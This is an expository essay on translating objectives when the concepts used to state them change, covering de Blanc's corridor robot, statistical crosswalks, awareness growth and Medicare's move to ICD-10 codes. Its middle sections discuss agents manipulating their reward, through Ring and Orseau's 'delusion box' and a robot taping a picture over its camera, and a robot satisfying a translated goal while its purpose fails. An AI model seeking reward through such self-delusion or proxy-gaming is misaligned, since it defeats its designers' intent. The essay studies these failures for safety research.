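# Carrying an objective across a change in the concepts used to state it

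## What happens to a goal when its terms are replaced

People write goals, rules and contracts in the categories they have at the time. A payment rule names diseases, a trade treaty names products, and a robot's designer names the places the robot should reach. These categories change when doctors revise their lists of diseases, statistical offices redraw their lists of industries, or physicists replace one theory of matter with another. The goal then refers to things that the current description of the world no longer includes or now arranges differently, and someone has to decide what the goal requires. Statisticians, lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have each worked on parts of this problem under different names.

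Shoppers used to choose light bulbs by the watt, for example, and someone who wanted a moderately bright lamp bought a 60-watt bulb. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, watts measure the energy a bulb uses and lumens measure its brightness. The difference hardly mattered when most household bulbs made light by heating a filament, because a 60-watt bulb of that kind gave about 800 lumens. An LED bulb gives the same 800 lumens for about 9 watts. A shopper who still has "60 watts" on a list must now work out what they wanted the 60 watts for.

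The shopping list is a simple example of an objective, which is any rule that determines which outcomes count as better. Other examples are a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome), a payment rule, an official target and a legal duty. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person, institution or machine describes the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its objective is stated in an ontology it has given up. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that must hold a region of space at a set temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, and it is no longer obvious how the machine should judge its success. A human parallel, from the online forum LessWrong, is a believer who loses faith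 in God and has to rebuild the aims that rested on that faith.

One way out of the crisis is to keep the objective and use a backward map, which translates each description in the new ontology into one in the old ontology, where the objective still applies. If U(s) is the value of an old state s, and φ(x) is the old state that corresponds to a new state x, then x is worth U(φ(x)). De Blanc worked out a way to find such a map for a robot whose corridor turns out to have five places instead of four. The "100W equivalent" label on an LED bulb also relies on a backward map. The bulb draws at most about 15 to 19 watts, according to BGR's *Here's What Happens If You Put A 100W LED Bulb*, but the label describes it in the old terms so that people can keep using old lists.

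The alternative, native conversion, is to rewrite the objective itself, term by term, in the new concepts. The shopper crosses out "60 watts" and writes "800 lumens". Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, faced the same choice on a far larger scale when it moved its payment rules to a new set of medical codes.

The translator usually starts from a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one classification to those of another. *A Unified Statistical and Computational Framework for Ex-Post Harmonisation of Aggregate Statistics* (Huang, 2024) describes it as a lookup table with at least two columns, one for the old codes and one for the new. Economists and official statisticians call it a correspondence table or a concordance.

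### How old categories relate to new ones

The simplest line in a crosswalk links one old category to one new category with the same members. Albania, for example, is AL in one international list of country codes, ALB in another and 008 in a third. Such a change leaves an objective intact. Few revisions consist only of these one-to-one links, though, and they may exist for only a limited number of codes, according to *Glossary:Correspondence table* (2021) from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. *Linking of Classifications by Linear Mappings*, a paper from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, sorts the remaining changes into four types, which can also be combined: a category can appear, disappear, split into several, or fuse with others.

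Suppose an objective gives 1 point for each item of kind A and 0 for each item of kind B, and a new classification splits A into A1 and A2. If A1 and A2 each get 1 point, the translated objective ranks every outcome exactly as the old one did. But the old objective does not settle whether the difference between A1 and A2 matters, because the people who wrote it were not considering that difference. They may have been picturing A2 and would have rejected A1 as inferior, or they might not have cared which they got.

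*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes such splits in the goals people set for AI systems. "Transparency" has split into clear explanation and faithful representation, and "consent" into explicit approval and a choice free of manipulation. A system can explain itself clearly and still misrepresent what it does, or win explicit approval from someone it has manipulated. A designer who asked for transparency before anyone drew the distinction did not say which kind to prefer.

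It is also easy to get the arithmetic of a split wrong. A statistical office that splits a category has to divide its total. In an illustrative table, Huang divides a joint figure for Belgium and Luxembourg by giving each country a weight of 0.5, which an ordinary two-column crosswalk has no place to record. Conversion software for Eurostat classifications divides a value equally among the new codes when nobody has supplied usable weights. Points per item do not divide in this way. If an A was worth 1 point, an A1 and an A2 are each worth 1, and halving them would cut the reward for items that have not changed. A quota of 100 items of kind A might become 50 of each new kind, or 100 of A1 and none of A2, and the crosswalk alone does not determine which.

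Sometimes a category has no counterpart. If the new classification drops A and puts nothing in its place, the objective loses its only source of points. If the new classification adds a category D for things that nobody had classified before, the old objective leaves D's value undefined rather than setting it to zero. When the Eurostat software has a full list of new codes, it enters 0 for any code without a match. That is a sensible default for a table of past output, but if an objective uses it, an agent will treat D as no better than B, though nobody made that judgement.

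In a many-to-many change, old categories are split and their parts combined into new ones. Suppose an A is worth 1 point and a B is worth 0, and 50 of each are sorted into two new categories. P gets 40 A's and 10 B's, and Q gets 10 A's and 40 B's. An item in P is then worth 0.8 points on average, and an item in Q 0.2. The objective survives as a preference for P over Q, although the ten A's in Q are as good as anything in P. Such changes can also alter totals when only the classification has changed. In 1997 the United States began to replace its industry classification, and *The Effects of Industry Classification Changes on US Employment Composition*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that many activities moved from manufacturing, wholesale trade or retail trade to another sector. A government that had pledged to keep manufacturing employment above a fixed number could break its pledge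 because of such a change, even if no worker changed jobs.

### Merged categories and averages

Merging categories is harmless for totals, as in Huang's table, which adds the East German figure to the West German one. But if an objective valued one of the merged categories and not the other, the merge removes the distinction on which every score depended.

Suppose the new classification combines A and B into a single category C. The obvious way to score C is from past frequencies. If 80 per cent of past C items were A, then a C is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 points on average. De Blanc's backward map gives the same answer, because it can return probabilities over old states instead of a single one.

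Suppose an agent has a budget of 100, and an A costs 2 to make while a B costs 1. Under the old objective, the best plan is to make 50 A's, which earns 50 points, while making 100 B's earns 0. The averaged objective reverses this order because it counts both as C's, giving 40 points to the 50 A's and 80 to the 100 B's. An agent following it will choose the B's even if it has no wish to cheat and can't tell an A from a B, because it only has to make the cheapest C it can.

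If a share s of N new items are A, the old objective gives sN points and the averaged objective gives 0.8N. The two totals are equal only if s is still 0.8, the share of A items when someone measured the mix.

Statisticians face this difficulty when they convert data from one classification to another. To find what share of an old class belongs in each new one, they use dual coding, which means describing the same cases in both classifications. Eurostat, which is now converting older series to the latest version of the European list of industries, needs business registers that carry both codes for at least one reference year. A single month may not be enough. Arbués and López (2011), in *On the error of backcast estimates using conversion matrices*, take an old class that covered food and beverages together and a new class for beverages alone. To estimate past beverage sales, a statistician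 multiplies the old combined total by the share that beverages had in the dual-coded period. If that period is December, the share is too small for the summer months, when beverage sales peak. They propose taking the share for each month from the same month of a dual-coded year.

This works because the seasons repeat, and because the way a statistical office divides its totals doesn't affect lemonade sales. An objective with money or effort behind it does affect what people produce. Once every C earns 0.8 points, the reward pushes producers towards B, and the 80 per cent figure comes from a time when B earned nothing. Repeated measurement would expose the shift, but anyone who can take the measurement can still tell A from B, and could have kept the distinction in the objective with some extra paperwork.

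Averages are needed only where the new description does not determine the old one. When a category is split, an item's new category determines its old one, so the map from new categories back to old ones is exact. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure in advance that its concepts will be recoverable from another agent's, whatever concepts the other agent uses. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain them by different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variable must account for everything the two observations have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if each observation alone determines the first agent's variable. The condition is necessary because the second agent might use either observation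 as its hidden variable, so the first agent's variable must be recoverable from each.

Temperature meets both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, widely separated portions have the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the fine detail of one portion carries no information about the fine detail of another. This suggests that de Blanc's machine could recover its goal from any physics that accounts for the same observations, even one without atoms. The result is less help with A and B, because some sets of observations have no variable that meets both conditions, and the theorem covers only agents that already make the same predictions about the observations.

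### What a translation may preserve

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that keeping a goal's effect constant through a change of ontology is many problems under one name. Some, including splits and merges, concern granularity (the level of detail in the description), and others concern context. The light bulb case seems to be a problem of context, since a watt is still the same quantity but is no longer a guide to brightness. A conversion table between units would not record why a shopper or a fire inspector had cared about watts.

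A translator may try to preserve the objective's verdicts, the roles of its terms, or its purpose. Preserving verdicts means each case gets the same judgement as before. Preserving roles means translating each term to whatever plays the same part in the new theory or model. Preserving purpose means the objective still serves the reason for having it, even if some verdicts change.

Translation by role and translation by purpose can conflict. Suppose a school forbids bulbs above 60 watts in its desk lamps because of the risk of fire, which BGR gives as the reason light fixtures have a maximum wattage. The school's supplier now grades bulbs by lumens, the role watts used to have for buyers. A translation by role sets the limit at 800 lumens, which excludes an LED marked "100W equivalent" because it is brighter than that. A translation by purpose allows the same LED, because it draws less than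 20 watts, well within what the lamp can handle. The school's past verdicts don't settle the question, because it had never judged an LED.

For other bulbs, the three differ in other ways. The school had always refused a tinted 75-watt filament bulb that gives only 700 lumens, but the 800-lumen limit would allow it. If the caretaker finds that the lampshades scorch at 50 watts, the rule's purpose requires banning the 60-watt bulb, which the school has always allowed.

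Philosophers who study the deliberate redesign of concepts similarly ask whether a redefined word still concerns the same topic. Several have proposed rival accounts of what has to stay the same. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) hold that people can reasonably care about several distinct things when a word is redefined, and that the best way to weigh them depends on the context.

Appealing to what the authors intended does not remove the choice, because intent is itself in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* reports that legal theorists have no consensus even on what interpreters are trying to find. Textualists give priority to the enacted words. Intentionalists look for the lawmakers' intentions, and purposivists look for the purpose one should attribute to a statute on the assumption that reasonable people passed it. "Intention" also has several senses.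 It may mean an actual psychological state of the lawmaking body, a rationale that courts treat as the body's intention (such as what a bill's sponsors said in debate), or the intention that a reasonable person would attribute to the body. If half the school's governors voted for the bulb rule to prevent fires and half to cut the electricity bill, they may have had no actual shared intention, though the minutes may still record an official reason.

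The same difficulty arises for machines. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls "human intentions" an underspecified target. It cites Gabriel's (2020) distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, any of which a designer might mean.

Even when people agree on a rule, there can be two interpretations of what they meant by it. The US Constitution reserves the presidency for a "natural born Citizen". The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical person whom people at the time of ratification wrongly believed was born abroad. They would have judged this person ineligible, but the rule they adopted makes the person eligible.

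## A robot finds that its corridor has five places, not four

A robot believes it is in a corridor with four places. Its objective gives 1 point for standing at the right end and 0 for standing anywhere else. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. Its sensor shows whether the robot is at the left end, the right end or neither. The robot then learns the corridor has five places. De Blanc used this example to test a procedure that finds a backward map without anyone having to say which new place corresponds to which old one.

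Most people would expect the robot to go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows that a weak case can be made for the place one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than the robot thought. He finds any other answer counterintuitive.

### Finding the map

The procedure works on finite state models, which have a finite list of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the reading can be partly random.

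A model with n states has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x. Column j of Tˣ gives the probability of each next state when the agent does x in state j. In the old model of the corridor, the column for a step right from place three has a 1 in the row for place four and zeros elsewhere. A single output matrix A, with one row for each possible reading, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model's matrices, and the subscript 1 marks the new model's. Both models use the same actions and readings.

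For each new state, the backward map φ gives probabilities over the old states, so it is also a matrix, with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. The translated objective, U∘φ, gives each new state the average of the old states' values, weighted by these probabilities. If φ sends a new state to the old right end with probability 0.3, that new state is worth 0.3 points. Medicare's table for converting new medical codes back into old ones is a practical case of the same formula.

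De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the states of one gives the other, φ should be that renaming. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly a renaming. The third requirement matters most in practice, because nobody needs to translate between two copies of the same model. De Blanc expects it to apply because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

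To measure "nearly", he borrows bisimulation from computer science. Two models bisimulate each other if either can be used to make the other's predictions. This requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse of φ. φ translates a new state into an old one, the old model predicts the result of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates that prediction back. The translated prediction should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from an old state, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

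The size of any mismatch is its Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the true probabilities are pᵢ and the approximate ones are qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the two agree and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen. With D standing for the divergence added up over all the columns of a matrix, the procedure looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

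Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in the paper has an extra φ or φ⁻¹ in each of the last two terms that does not fit the matrix dimensions. The version here follows the paper's description in words.

### What the search found

Every move and reading in the corridor is certain, so each column adds −ln q to the total, where q is the probability that the translation gives to what happens. At new place five the robot sees the right end, and the only old place with that reading is place four. If φ sends new place five to old place four with probability q, the amount added is 0 at q = 1, about 0.69 at q = ½, and infinite at q = 0.

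The same term rules out the idea that the robot should stop one step short. For new place four to be worth close to a full point, φ would have to map it almost entirely to the old right end, and the old model would then predict a reading that the robot does not get in place four. The three middle places all give the reading "neither", so only the predicted moves distinguish them.

De Blanc searched by hill-climbing: a program starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total until no small change helps. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though a better map may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

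| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | Value under U∘φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new middle place corresponds about equally to the two old middle places. The right end keeps its point, so the robot walks there, as most people would expect.

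De Blanc observes that a round trip through both maps, in either direction, nearly recovers the starting state. This is true of the ends but overstates the recovery of the middle place, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and to one of its two neighbours with a probability of about 0.715. Predictions also become less accurate. A robot that steps right from the middle place arrives at place four, but the old model, working through φ, gives old place three and the old right end a probability of one half each. Translated back, that gives place four a probability of 0.36 and the right end about 0.5. These errors don't affect the robot's choice, because the objective gives no points for the middle of the corridor.

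De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. As it stands, it also cannot handle a change of sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. Ten runs on one small corridor, where the answer was obvious beforehand, give little evidence of how the method would do on a hard case.

### Where the translated objective goes wrong

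A robot that learns its corridor has five places, not four, will often also learn how the new places correspond to the old ones. Suppose a floor plan shows that the old second place is really two places. New places two and three then both correspond to old place two, and a search that splits new place three evenly between old places two and three ignores this. The discovery that makes an agent change its ontology often supplies such a mapping, and when it does, there is little reason to reconstruct one from the structure of the models alone.

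Objectives that can be met to different degrees raise a different problem. Suppose a corridor has ten places, worth 0 to 9 points from left to right, and turns out to have a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. The simplest φ maps each block of ten new places to one old place. Under U∘φ, places 40 to 49 are then all worth 4 points, and place 50 is worth 5. A robot at place 40 gains nothing by moving to 45, though its designers presumably wanted it to go as far right as it could.

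Because φ is probabilistic, a place near the edge of a block can belong partly to the next one. If the four places in de Blanc's corridor had been worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, his φ would have made the five new ones worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, which is a reasonable slope. But that is partly luck. The procedure chooses φ for its predictions, without using U, so it doesn't guarantee a smooth result in a longer corridor.

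One could instead require only that each block of new places keeps the old value on average, and then choose the smoothest objective that does this. The values of places 40 to 49 would rise from 3.55 to 4.45, averaging 4. Someone still has to decide that the designers wanted a smooth objective. If they had meant the scores as grades, with a real difference between a 4 and a 5 and none within a grade, the staircase would be correct.

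The method also fails when a split separates things that look the same to the robot. Suppose the corridor does have four places, but the right end turns out to be two states. The designers wanted the robot there because its weight presses a plate in the floor, which keeps a ventilation fan running. They wrote "right end" because they assumed that anything there would be on the plate. In the new model, a robot that steps right from place three stops beside the plate. One more push to the right puts it on the plate, and further pushes keep it there. A step left from either position takes it back to place three. The sensor reads "right end" in both positions, so any series of moves produces the same readings from either one.

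φ sends both positions to the old right end. That is the only old place with the right reading, and a step left from it leads to place three, as it should. U∘φ therefore gives 1 point to each. The robot stops beside the plate with full marks and the fan off, and has no reason to make the extra push. Its designers might not notice for some time, since the robot is at the right-hand wall, where it always used to stand.

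A longer search would not help, since the sum contains only transition and output matrices, which hold no information about fans. With this φ, the sum cannot fall below about 1.9, because the old model cannot predict whether the robot is on the plate or beside it. That minimum shows that something is lost, but it would be the same if the plate were a patch of paint. De Blanc's first requirement, that φ depend on structure alone, makes this unavoidable. His translation preserves every verdict that the old objective could express, but the purpose in this case depended on a distinction missing from that objective.

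### Objectives that never need translating

A well-designed agent might never face such a crisis. A standard learning agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis it can entertain, and learns by shifting probability among them. If the designers write the utility function in the same terms as those hypotheses, the agent never abandons its ontology. A robot whose hypotheses all describe four-place corridors, and which finds that crossing one sometimes takes an extra step, will conclude that its wheels slip, and its objective will still apply without translation.

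This removes the crisis for the agent but not for the designers. The robot with the slipping wheels still ends up at the right-hand wall, so no harm is done. But an agent that had to explain quantum physics in terms of little solid atoms might pursue something that no longer matches what its designers meant by an atom. De Blanc's practical suggestion lies between the two positions. The programmer would give the agent a family of ontologies, write the utility function for one of them, and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would start with a complete objective, but only for ontologies in the family, and the translations would have the same weaknesses as before.

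Another way to avoid translation is to define utility over percepts, the agent's raw inputs. The list of possible inputs stays the same however often the agent revises its theory of what lies behind them. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and acts to maximise the reward that arrives through one of its input channels. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to reason about ideal agents. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

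*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out an argument by Ring and Orseau that makes this worry precise. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and r the average reward it can earn without using it, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least P and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the box is the better choice whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.91 for r = 0.9. An agent that explores can become arbitrarily certain that the box exists, and will then use it. The corridor robot could do the same by taping a picture of the right-hand wall over its camera. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs.

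In Hibbard's own proposal, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. This removes the incentive for self-delusion, because a picture on the camera does not change where the model places the robot. Hibbard supports this with two worked examples but no general proof. The proposal also brings back the problem of translation, because nobody knows in advance what the learned model will contain. The designer has to supply specifications, such as descriptions or images, for the agent to match against structures in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Someone who wants a machine to make diamonds would need a specification of diamond that still matches something in the model after the machine has revised its physics.

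Even an objective over percepts leaves something to interpret. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions over the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict the history only up to a point, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. The missing probability might be the chance that the agent dies, or it might only mean that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but carries a one-half chance that the history ends, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. If an ended history earns nothing more, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If the agent instead rescales the remaining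 probabilities to add up to 1, as one common proposal does, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 and becomes the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Decision theorists have studied a milder version of the robot's problem, which they call growing awareness. In the usual Bayesian account, an agent learns by ruling out possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This account leaves no way to add a possibility, as people do when they think of something that had never occurred to them.

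Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the list of states from the acts an agent thinks it can perform and the consequences it thinks they can have. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences make 2² = 4 states. If the agent learns of a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them entirely new. If it learns of a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two.

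The theory assumes that the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences as it did before. It also assumes that when a new consequence enlarges the list of states, the agent keeps its ranking of any two acts that differ only in the old states. Karni and Vierø add the standard axioms of expected utility, with a similar condition for new acts, and prove that the agent keeps its old utilities, apart from the choice of scale, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states. If an old state has split, its parts together count as the old state. The theory is called "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary Bayesian learning also keeps the ratios among the possibilities that survive.

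Suppose the robot thought a floorboard was solid with probability 0.8 and loose with probability 0.2, and now realises that there might be no floorboard there, only a hole. The ratio of solid to loose must stay at 4 to 1. If the hole gets a probability of 0.1, the others become 0.72 and 0.18. If it gets 0.5, they become 0.4 and 0.1. The theory allows either, because it does not fix the probability of a new event. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either. Their theory also does not fix the utility of falling down the hole. Utilities for the old consequences carry over, and the agent's new preferences determine the rest.

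This account does not need φ because the old consequences stay on the list. If "standing at the right end" is still a consequence in the new corridor, it is still worth one point. Karni and Vierø's theorems do not cover an agent that assigned its utilities to consequences involving atoms and then adopts a physics without atoms, because those consequences are no longer on the list.

Even when the old terms survive, critics doubt that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) describes a guest who hears someone singing in the shower of a flat. The guest gives a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, the only tenant. It then occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. A sensible guest might now give the landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2. The landlord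 and Bob are still equally likely, but the probability that a tenant is singing has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, while the probability that the landlord is singing has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

Mahtani then describes someone who is about to see a coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of tails should stay at 0.5, so some of the lion's probability has to move to Stonehenge. The two stories have the same logical form, since "Bob" and "a tenant" were equally probable before the discovery, as were "lion" and "tails". Yet the ratio of landlord to Bob should stay fixed in the flat example, and the ratio of heads to tails should stay fixed in the coin example. If every ratio had to stay fixed, the new possibility would get a probability of zero. Mahtani concludes that the right answer depends on the person's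 existing unconscious attitudes towards the possibility they had not considered.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. You see your partner enter your best friend's house after promising to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair becomes less likely relative to a warm friendship, though you were already aware of both possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness can change how a person understands any of their old beliefs, so no general rule can pick out some of them as unaffected.

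Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by dividing the change into two stages. A theory must first describe how the agent's set of possibilities has changed, and only then propose a rule for spreading belief over them. The robot likewise needs a map between the two corridors before it can assign values to the new places. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even a slight doubt about its prior may switch to a different one when it becomes aware of something new, and so may not appear to follow reverse Bayesianism.

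These disputes are about belief. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* takes the agent's basic values as given, though it does propose a rule for preferences. Under this rule, if you expect that thinking of more possibilities would make you prefer staying at home to going to the beach, and would change nothing else about you, you should not prefer the beach now. The rule governs what an agent may expect of its later preferences but does not determine what they will be.

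London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, apply a similar principle to an option that splits. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first each sees only "divide the orange" or "fight over it". On reflection they find several ways to divide it, and learn that the arborist wants the seeds while the baker wants the rind. Suppose an option A splits into two parts, which will turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability of the first part given A. Before the agent examines the split, its value for A should equal the average it expects, E[q u₁ + (1 − q)u₂].

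If the two places at the robot's right end were equally likely, this would permit 2 points on the plate and 0 beside it, or 1 point for each. U∘φ always gives 1 point for each. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by pausing to refine its values before it acts, since it can then choose the better part. The arborist can do this by asking what the orange is for. The robot's objective doesn't record what the right end was for, so the robot would have to ask its designers.

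Entirely new outcomes have no old values to average, so theorists have to supply a value. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to agents who expect to discover consequences that they cannot yet describe, and give those consequences a utility. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the value of an action is a weighted average of the expected value of the outcomes the agent knows about and a value v* that it assigns to the unknown ones. If the known part is worth 1 and the unknown part has a weight of 0.1, the action is worth 0.9 + 0.1v*, which is 1 if v* is 1 and −1.1 if v* is −20. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) assumes that a state the agent had never conceived of is, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state. That may be a prudent assumption for a robot entering an unfamiliar place, but it cannot be derived from the old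 objective.

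## Medicare payment rules moved to a new set of medical codes

Medicare faced a larger version of the problem De Blanc's robot had in carrying its objective from four places to five. It had to move its hospital payment rules, which then distributed roughly $119 billion a year, from a set of about 18,000 medical codes to a new set of about 141,000.

American hospitals had reported diagnoses and procedures since 1979 in ICD-9-CM, the US version of the ninth International Classification of Diseases. On 1 October 2015, after two delays, they switched to two larger code sets, together called ICD-10: ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for hospital procedures. Mills, Butler and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital Payments*, count 14,025 diagnosis codes and 3,824 procedure codes in the old system, against 69,101 and 71,957 in the new one. Much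 of the growth comes from added detail, such as which side of the body an injury is on or how a surgeon reached the site of an operation. The payment software recognised only the old codes.

### How codes determine a payment

Medicare pays for a hospital stay according to its Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Group (MS-DRG). Each group has a weight that largely determines the payment. A program called a grouper assigns the stay to a group, based mainly on the codes on the hospital's claim.

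The grouper first uses the principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, to choose one of 25 broad categories, such as diseases of the digestive system. The principal diagnosis also determines a provisional medical group within that category, though an operation can move the stay to a surgical group. The grouper then checks the patient's other diagnoses for a complication or comorbidity (a CC) or a major one (an MCC). An inguinal hernia repair, for example, goes to MS-DRG 350 if the patient has an MCC, to 351 with only a CC, and to 352 with neither. In the 2013 weights, a CC raised the weight of a stay for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, from 0.7072 to 0.9521.

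The objective here consists of about 500 lists of codes and a program, called the grouper, that acts on them, according to *Converting MS-DRGs 26.0 to ICD-10-CM and ICD-10-PCS*, a report by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Many of the lists must not overlap, because if the same principal diagnosis were on two of them, the grouper would get two answers instead of one and stop.

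### A dictionary between the old codes and the new

CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced a crosswalk called the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs). It has separate files for each direction, because the best translation from old code to new may not be the best from new to old. The US health department's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* gives the example of an injured renal artery. The old code does not record the side, so it translates to a new code for an unspecified injury on an unspecified side. The new codes for a torn right artery and a torn left artery both translate back to the old one.

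The GEMs match codes by their complete meaning, which includes the title and every condition that the official index assigns to the code. Both systems have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the GEMs do not treat the two as equivalent because the new one includes rhinoscleroma, an infection of the nose that used to have its own code. Some codes have no counterpart, such as the new diagnosis code for type O, Rh-positive blood.

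Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, is a simple example of codes being split. Its four old codes recorded which part of the bowel was affected. Each became seven new codes, which also record complications such as bleeding, a blockage or an abscess. CMS replaced the four codes on its payment list with all 28, so the payment stays the same whichever new code applies.

Under the old codes, bleeding from the oesophagus had its own code, which put patients in a payment group for major oesophageal disorders. A catch-all code for other diseases of the oesophagus put patients in a group for miscellaneous digestive disorders. The new code K22.8 merges the two old codes. CMS can assign it to only one of the groups, so some patients will change groups whichever one CMS chooses.

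A cluster is a set of codes that together translate a single code in the other system. For example, surgeons sometimes bring the small intestine to an opening in the abdomen, called a stoma, and later close the opening. The closure had one old code but needs two new ones, one for repairing the intestine and one for repairing the abdominal wall at the stoma. The intestinal repair alone belongs with major bowel procedures, the stoma repair alone with anal and stomal procedures, and the two together with minor bowel procedures. A list of single codes can't represent this, so the grouper has to check whether both codes are present.

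Researchers in Illinois used 2010 claims from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to measure how often the mappings were convoluted. They called a mapping convoluted when several old and new codes overlapped in a more complex way than a one-to-one match or a plain split or merge. Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018), in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, found convoluted mappings for 25 per cent of the diagnosis codes that internal medicine doctors used. These codes accounted for 30 per cent of the doctors' payments. In emergency medicine, 27 per cent of 1,830 codes had convoluted mappings, according to *The complexity and challenges of the international classification*. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) summarises two broader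 Illinois studies, which found convoluted mappings for 36 per cent of diagnosis codes and 55 per cent of procedure codes.

Caskey and colleagues also had practising doctors judge 295 of the codes for clinical accuracy. The doctors found that the mappings for 43 per cent of them lost, changed or confusingly divided information. "Pain in joint involving multiple sites", for example, became pain in an unspecified joint. Of the 295 codes, 235 were chosen because their mappings were convoluted, so the 43 per cent figure does not describe the whole code set. The doctors also agreed only moderately at first, and settled their differences by discussion.

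A convoluted mapping does not always change a payment. Pneumonia caused by *Staphylococcus aureus* had two old codes, depending on whether the bacterium resisted the antibiotic methicillin, and has one new code. Both old codes counted as MCCs, so merging them does not affect the grouper's output. Of the 16,845 new codes that CMS considered for its lists of CCs and MCCs, only 99 had old counterparts that the payment rules treated differently.

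### Replace the lists or translate the claims

CMS described two strategies for any organisation whose software relied on the old codes. The first, native conversion, was to replace every list of old codes with a list of the corresponding new codes and leave the program's logic unchanged. CMS chose this for the MS-DRGs, aiming to put each hospital stay in the same group as under the old codes. The second was to use a backward map to convert each new code on a claim into an old one, then run the old software on the result, much as U∘φ did for the robot.

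The two strategies are similar because native conversion also began with a translation from new codes to old. To convert a list, CMS took each old code on it and found all the new codes that the GEMs translate back to that code. It used the new-to-old file because hospitals could submit any valid new code, and many new codes never appear as translations in the old-to-new file. If every new code had exactly one old counterpart and there were no clusters, both strategies would assign any given stay to the same group.

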